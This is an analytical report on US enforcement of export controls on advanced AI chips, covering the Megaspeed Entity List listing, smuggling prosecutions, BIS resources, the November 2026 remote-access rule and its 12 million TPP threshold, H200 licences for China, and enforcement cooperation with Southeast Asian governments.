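The government can put a company on the Entity List without going to court. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes with the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2024). Removing one takes a unanimous vote.

The committee listed Megaspeed and six related firms because of a "significant risk" that they were "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the rule, notes that the rule contains no finding that diversion took place. One of the six is Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that financed Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips, according to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*.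 Even if that is true, it doesn't rebut a decision based on future risk.

The practical effect of the Megaspeed listing is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, criticised Commerce for leaving out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Without it, he said, the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia's AI processors, since TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware disagrees because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse any licence, and the outlet's reading seems right for controlled chips. The possible loophole is for slower chips, which that rule doesn't cover.

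The listing also makes later cases easier to prove. BIS treats any transaction with a listed company as a warning sign, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. A reseller that now supplies Megaspeed would find it very hard to claim it had no reason for suspicion.

### How the other cases began

Public accounts of the main US cases describe the alleged schemes in detail but contain little about how investigators discovered them. The table is based on government announcements and press reports, and the amounts are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

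| Case | Amount | Status | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | None alleged in court | Under investigation, on the Entity List | Commerce's monitoring |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged | Not stated |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers sold, $510 million of them sent to China in spring 2025 | Three people charged; a co-founder pleads not guilty | Not stated |
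| Greg Lui | $300 million of chips | Arrested around 1 October 2026 | Not stated |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million for the largest order, which failed | In custody or surrendered in March 2026 | Not stated |
| Florida | 400 A100s shipped, two more attempts stopped | Charged | Not stated |

Officials have disclosed the first lead in only one case in the table, which is also the only one without a charge. That lead came from monitoring by Commerce. One case is too few to conclude that data work rarely leads to prosecutions. Prosecutors don't have to tell the public how they found a suspect, and they often have reasons not to, such as protecting an informant or keeping a method secret. The other cases may also have begun with data.

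Some details suggest other sources. In the Zheng case, a company's compliance staff had turned down a large suspicious order more than two years before the arrests, but Gerut doesn't say whether they reported it. Nvidia told Gerut that its checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, without naming any. 2CRSi says it reported one of its customers.

The Florida defendants allegedly set up a fake property company in Tampa to send chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Law enforcement stopped two more deals, one for 10 Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other for 50 H200s. Agents must have known about those deals before the goods arrived, perhaps from an informant, a watched account or an undercover buyer. The published account doesn't identify the source.

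In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and others used the sales to OBON to get servers to China. Super Micro isn't a defendant. Surveillance footage shows someone using a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off server boxes. Engadget explains that the group allegedly moved stickers onto dummy machines to deceive compliance officers. The footage would be strong evidence of concealment, but agents may have obtained it long after the case began.

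Greg Lui appears to be the Earthmade Computer owner whose arrest the Justice Department announced on 1 October, since the dates and amounts match. Gatekeeper went further than the other cases. Hsu pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, five months after the last Gatekeeper shipments, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. Agents arrested Benlin Yuan, who runs the US subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, on 28 November and Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology firm, on 3 December. The charges against Yuan and Gong remain allegations.

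Justice Department policy encourages companies to report their own violations, which would give investigators more leads. A company that does so promptly, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can now expect prosecutors not to charge it. Alvarez & Marsal, which advises companies on compliance, notes that in two recent cases, which it doesn't clearly identify, the government found the violations through its own enforcement work. The policy offers little to a company that exists only to smuggle, so reports are more likely to come from manufacturers and distributors.

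### Agents, money and results

BIS spent $87 million in fiscal 2025 on enforcement across all the products it controls. Peters told Congress that "our resources are spread thin" even after a recent increase. The administration had proposed raising the budget by 123 percent for 2026, an increase of about $107 million if the percentage applies to the $87 million. Congress approved an increase of $44 million, about two-fifths of that amount.

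The administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for all of BIS in fiscal 2027. Gerut reports that this would double the export-control workforce, which implies about 540 positions now. Those positions include licensing officers, engineers and lawyers, so BIS has far fewer agents than that, but the published figures don't give the number of agents. The 2026 funding also pays for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. An officer in Taiwan would be close to the factories that ship AI servers to Southeast Asia.

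Peters defended the budget by citing the money enforcement brings in. In fiscal 2025, enforcement produced $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, about 3.2 times its funding. The ratio depends heavily on a few large cases. The Cadence settlement, worth more than $140 million including the Justice Department's share, probably accounts for about half of the total.

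The same caution applies to the joint statement's claim that penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. BIS's penalties against Cadence and Applied Materials total $347 million, more than 80 percent of the nearly $420 million in semiconductor-related penalties and forfeitures that Gerut counted over the year to May 2026. Those two cases concerned design software and manufacturing equipment, and both companies keep offices, records and money in the United States. A shell company in Bangkok with rented premises can close, so a civil fine threatens it much less.

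For chips, the number of people charged is a better measure. The departments report 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, accused of smuggling what Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* calls "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. The five US prosecutions in the table involve about a dozen people, so they probably make up most of that count. Most of the dollar total comes from the Super Micro case. The count covers charges rather than convictions, and several of the defendants have not yet been tried.

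David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most export investigations take years. The Super Micro case moved faster, at least when measured from the alleged conduct. Prosecutors charged the defendants less than a year after the spring 2025 shipments. Older schemes took longer to reach charges. Zheng, Kelly and English allegedly began working together in May 2023, almost three years before their arrests, and Lui's alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors generally have five years from an offence to bring charges. BIS wants Congress to extend the limit to ten years, because the time to bring charges over 2023 shipments will otherwise run out during 2028.

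## Licensing decisions and cooperation between governments

Prosecutors can act on data only if it shows illegal conduct. Until November 2026, companies generally assumed that a Chinese firm could legally rent restricted chips in another country, and more data on those rentals would not have made them offences. Officials decide what to forbid and what to license, and they depend on other governments to inspect buildings or arrest suspects abroad.

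### What was legal before November 2026

BIS wrote the export regulations to cover transfers of items such as chips, software and technical information. It had advised cloud companies that the regulations didn't cover selling computing capacity because the provider sends the customer none of these items, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023, BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But BIS didn't expressly include chips that a data centre outside China bought to rent to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out.

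In May 2025, BIS issued a narrower warning that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies would be a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). An exporter who saw that flag had to ask questions, but training an ordinary commercial model was not a prohibited use.

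Tencent's rental of 15,000 B200s in Japan fell into this gap. Even if a perfect classifier had recorded every training run on those chips, BIS would have had no clear violation to pursue. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Even if he was right, renting the servers broke no settled rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports that his complaint helped bring about the November rule.

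BIS now holds that the 2023 control already applied when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review objects that this makes the ban retroactive, and BIS's earlier advice supports the objection. An operator can use its billing records to check whether a Chinese customer used more than half of its computing power in 2024. Whether that was an offence depends on the meaning of "for an entity", which a court would have to decide if BIS brought a case.

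A related dispute concerns chips that Chinese-owned companies bought outside China. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department published guidance confirming that such sales need a licence, but it let companies that had already bought chips without one keep using them until further notice. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, criticised the guidance in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). It argued that Commerce had created a loophole in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the Biden framework without making clear whether the licence requirement still applied. FDD wants Commerce to start withdrawing the chips and Congress to investigate how many chips Chinese firms bought.

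FDD's claim that the licence duty was part of the Biden framework is weak. The duty dates from October 2023, and Mondaq's summary of the May 2025 announcement listed it among the controls that BIS was leaving in place, so sellers who read the announcement carefully had little excuse for ignoring it. FDD's complaint about enforcement is stronger, because a company that broke the rule could keep its chips while one that obeyed it went without. FDD also criticised Commerce for not making chip producers check where their orders went. Commerce partly addressed this in November by requiring exporters to find out who owns their customers' customers.

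### The 12 million TPP limit

Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or will do so. The companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. At 15,832 TPP for each H100:

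12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

It therefore takes 758 H100s to cross the limit, and these fit in 95 servers with eight chips each. With the newer B200, it takes 334 chips, which fit in five racks of 72.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it needs about 1.1 megawatts, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The Biden framework would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster would take a little over a year to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The limit therefore covers many customers who could not train a leading model. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit.

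The 12 million TPP limit applies to the capacity available to the covered companies, not to the size of the building. BIS adds up that capacity across "linked data centers", which WilmerHale describes as sites that share resources and work as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting 1,500 H100s between two such sites. Deciding whether two sites that occasionally exchange jobs are linked will take judgement.

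The 2023 control, as BIS now reads it, depends on a customer's share of the data centre, while the 2026 control depends on an absolute amount. Either can apply without the other:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented by one Chinese company | More than half? (2023 control) | More than 12 million TPP? (2026 control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | Yes, 70% | No, 11.1 million |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | No, 2% | Yes, 15.8 million |
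| 50,000 | 30,000 | Yes, 60% | Yes, 475 million |

Software can repeat this calculation every night from an operator's rental records if the operator knows who its customers are. BIS also expects the exporter to obtain the data centre's customer checks, including checks on whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer directly or through other companies. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

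That presumption makes BIS much less dependent on detection. A chip's failure to respond to a location check proves little, but if a data centre operator refuses to identify its customers and a seller ships anyway, that can now be enough for a case against the seller, even if nobody detects a prohibited rental.

BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer, so an operator that takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips are delivered needs a licence even though no chip moves. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts computing that a customer uses only to rank or suggest products and content, as a shopping site does, if the supplier files a report. Verifying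 such use from telemetry would be difficult, because the published classifiers are designed to tell training from inference, and a shopping site's recommender and a chatbot both run inference.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, since their chips have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore still rent H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule.

BIS may also lack the legal power to enforce all of this. It had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority over cloud access. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports did not reach remote access, and his bill has passed the House, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). It has not become law. Before BIS issued the rule, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie said it was "widely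 acknowledged" that Commerce couldn't regulate such access. BIS has partly avoided the problem by attaching the licence to the export of the chips. The legal basis for this is weakest when the chips arrived legally years ago and only the operator's customers have changed.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule's licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. Buyers with a US parent are exempt if monthly reports are filed by the first business day of the next month. Each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This will give BIS a far more detailed record of US-owned buyers than any trade statistics. The reports don't have to include serial numbers, however, so BIS could compare the quantities with an inspector's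 count but couldn't trace a particular rack as Gigabyte did after the discovery in Shanghai. The exemption doesn't cover the rental limit, which applies to American operators as well.

When BIS reviews an application, it considers how well the country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Commerce has also warned that it may add names to the Entity List or restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

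Analysts could give officials useful figures for these reviews, such as the gap in mirror statistics, the share of end-use checks that a government allowed and the days it took to answer a request. But no formula converts those figures into a licensing decision, and officials also weigh matters unrelated to diversion. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was exempting approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates from licence requirements. The announcement gave no figures on diversion, but cited the country's commitment to prevent it, its military partnership with the United States and its promise of matching investments in American data infrastructure.

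### H200 licences for China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the conditions in a January 2026 rule. A seller has to show that the exports won't reduce the production capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. The rule also caps the volume at 50 percent of the product's US sales.

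Commerce reportedly approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, though Chinese buyers may have bought fewer. The approved chips would equal about 900,000 H100e if all were H200s, or about 1.2 million if all were AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e. The two Malaysian seizures of 2026 totaled 102 servers. If each server held eight chips, Malaysian officers seized 816 chips, or about one for every 1,100 that Commerce approved.

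The administration argues that these sales strengthen American technology companies. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that Trump said in November, referring to chips below the most advanced, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing." FDD objects that the approved models include one that parts of China's defence industry had asked for. The disagreement is about whether the sales are worth the computing power that China gains, so more accurate counts wouldn't resolve it.

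Before December 2025, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence of a violation. Investigators now have to check whether a licence covers it, and outside researchers can't see most licence records, so searching Chinese tenders for H200s is less useful for detecting smuggling. A B200 in a Chinese data centre is still clear evidence of a violation, because its TPP of 36,000 is well above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review.

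### Consent to inspections

BIS can make a buyer's cooperation a condition of a licence, but its officers can work in another country only if the government there agrees. Singapore agreed in June 2025, and during the joint visit to Megaspeed, BIS agents got an interview they had no power to compel.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a government permit to move high-performance US chips through the country, even in transit, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. Moving them without a permit is an offence under Malaysian law, which gives customs a reason to stop a shipment that breaks no other local law. Malaysian officials issue the permits and decide whom to prosecute, so The Decoder goes too far in describing the rule as making Malaysia an extension of US export controls.

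In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could then compare each operator's GPU imports with its power use without having to estimate either. BIS would see the results only if Malaysia chose to share them.

Taiwan's help matters because its companies build so many of the servers. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026 Taiwanese authorities detained an Nvidia employee suspected of falsifying documents, and that they later indicted nine people over Supermicro servers smuggled to China. Taiwanese prosecutors can arrest suspects and search offices in Taipei, which American agents could not do without Taiwan's permission.

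In China, US officers need the Commerce Ministry's agreement for an end-use check, and the ministry arranges the visit. BIS's main means of pressure is an October 2022 policy that applies when a government prevents a check on a company. After 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After 60 more days, it can start the process for the Entity List. The company can lose its suppliers because of its government's refusal, even though the check still hasn't happened.

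The conditions for H200 licences are consistent with this lack of access. The laboratory tests take place in the United States, and a buyer can document its customer screening on paper, so BIS can't learn from either who is using the chips a year later. Location verification would add little, because a licensed H200 is supposed to be in China. The main concern is whether a military unit or military supplier is using it, and a timed reply can't show that.

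### What the parties want

Senator Maria Cantwell and FDD both want Commerce to set tighter limits. According to MeriTalk, Cantwell accused the department of leaving the rental route open despite warnings and cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The November rule closes much of that route but leaves the H200 licences in place.

Nvidia has long argued against broad licensing. According to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), it called the Biden framework "unprecedented and misguided" in January 2025 and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". It has since accepted some limits on its customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia told data-centre operators in early November 2026 that 51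 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies.

That ratio would keep an operator within BIS's reading of the 2023 control, but not within the new limit. An operator with 50,000 H100s could rent 24,500 of them to Chinese customers and satisfy Nvidia, but those chips total about 388 million TPP, 32 times the amount that triggers the licence requirement.

The transit countries want the data-centre investment and don't want Washington to treat them as smuggling routes. Malaysia's trade ministry has said it "stands firm against any attempt to circumvent export controls" and has promised strict legal action against offenders. The November rule gives Malaysian companies a reason to complain, because a Malaysian operator in Johor needs a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can import without one if it files a monthly report.

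The rule also hurts some partners of the United States outside Southeast Asia. To stop Chinese designers from using foreign foundries, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips whose designers it has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli companies can't qualify as authorised, so their chip supply faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

Data analysis helps negotiators most when it lets them make specific requests. A US delegation in Kuala Lumpur could present the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records, subtract the part explained by Hong Kong's re-exports, and ask for the declarations from the months in which a gap remains. Malaysian officials could check this request against their own files, and would find it easier to grant than a general demand to stop smuggling. In return, they could ask for Nvidia's customer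 records, which their trade minister has already sought.

Malaysia would still have to decide whether catching smugglers is worth discouraging companies that want to build data centres there. The United States would have to decide what to offer, perhaps faster licences or an exemption like the one for American buyers. It would also have to answer other governments' requests. Singapore says it received little of the evidence it sought from US authorities in the Megaspeed case. A shared log of requests and reply dates would show which government was holding up a case, but both governments would have to agree to keep one.
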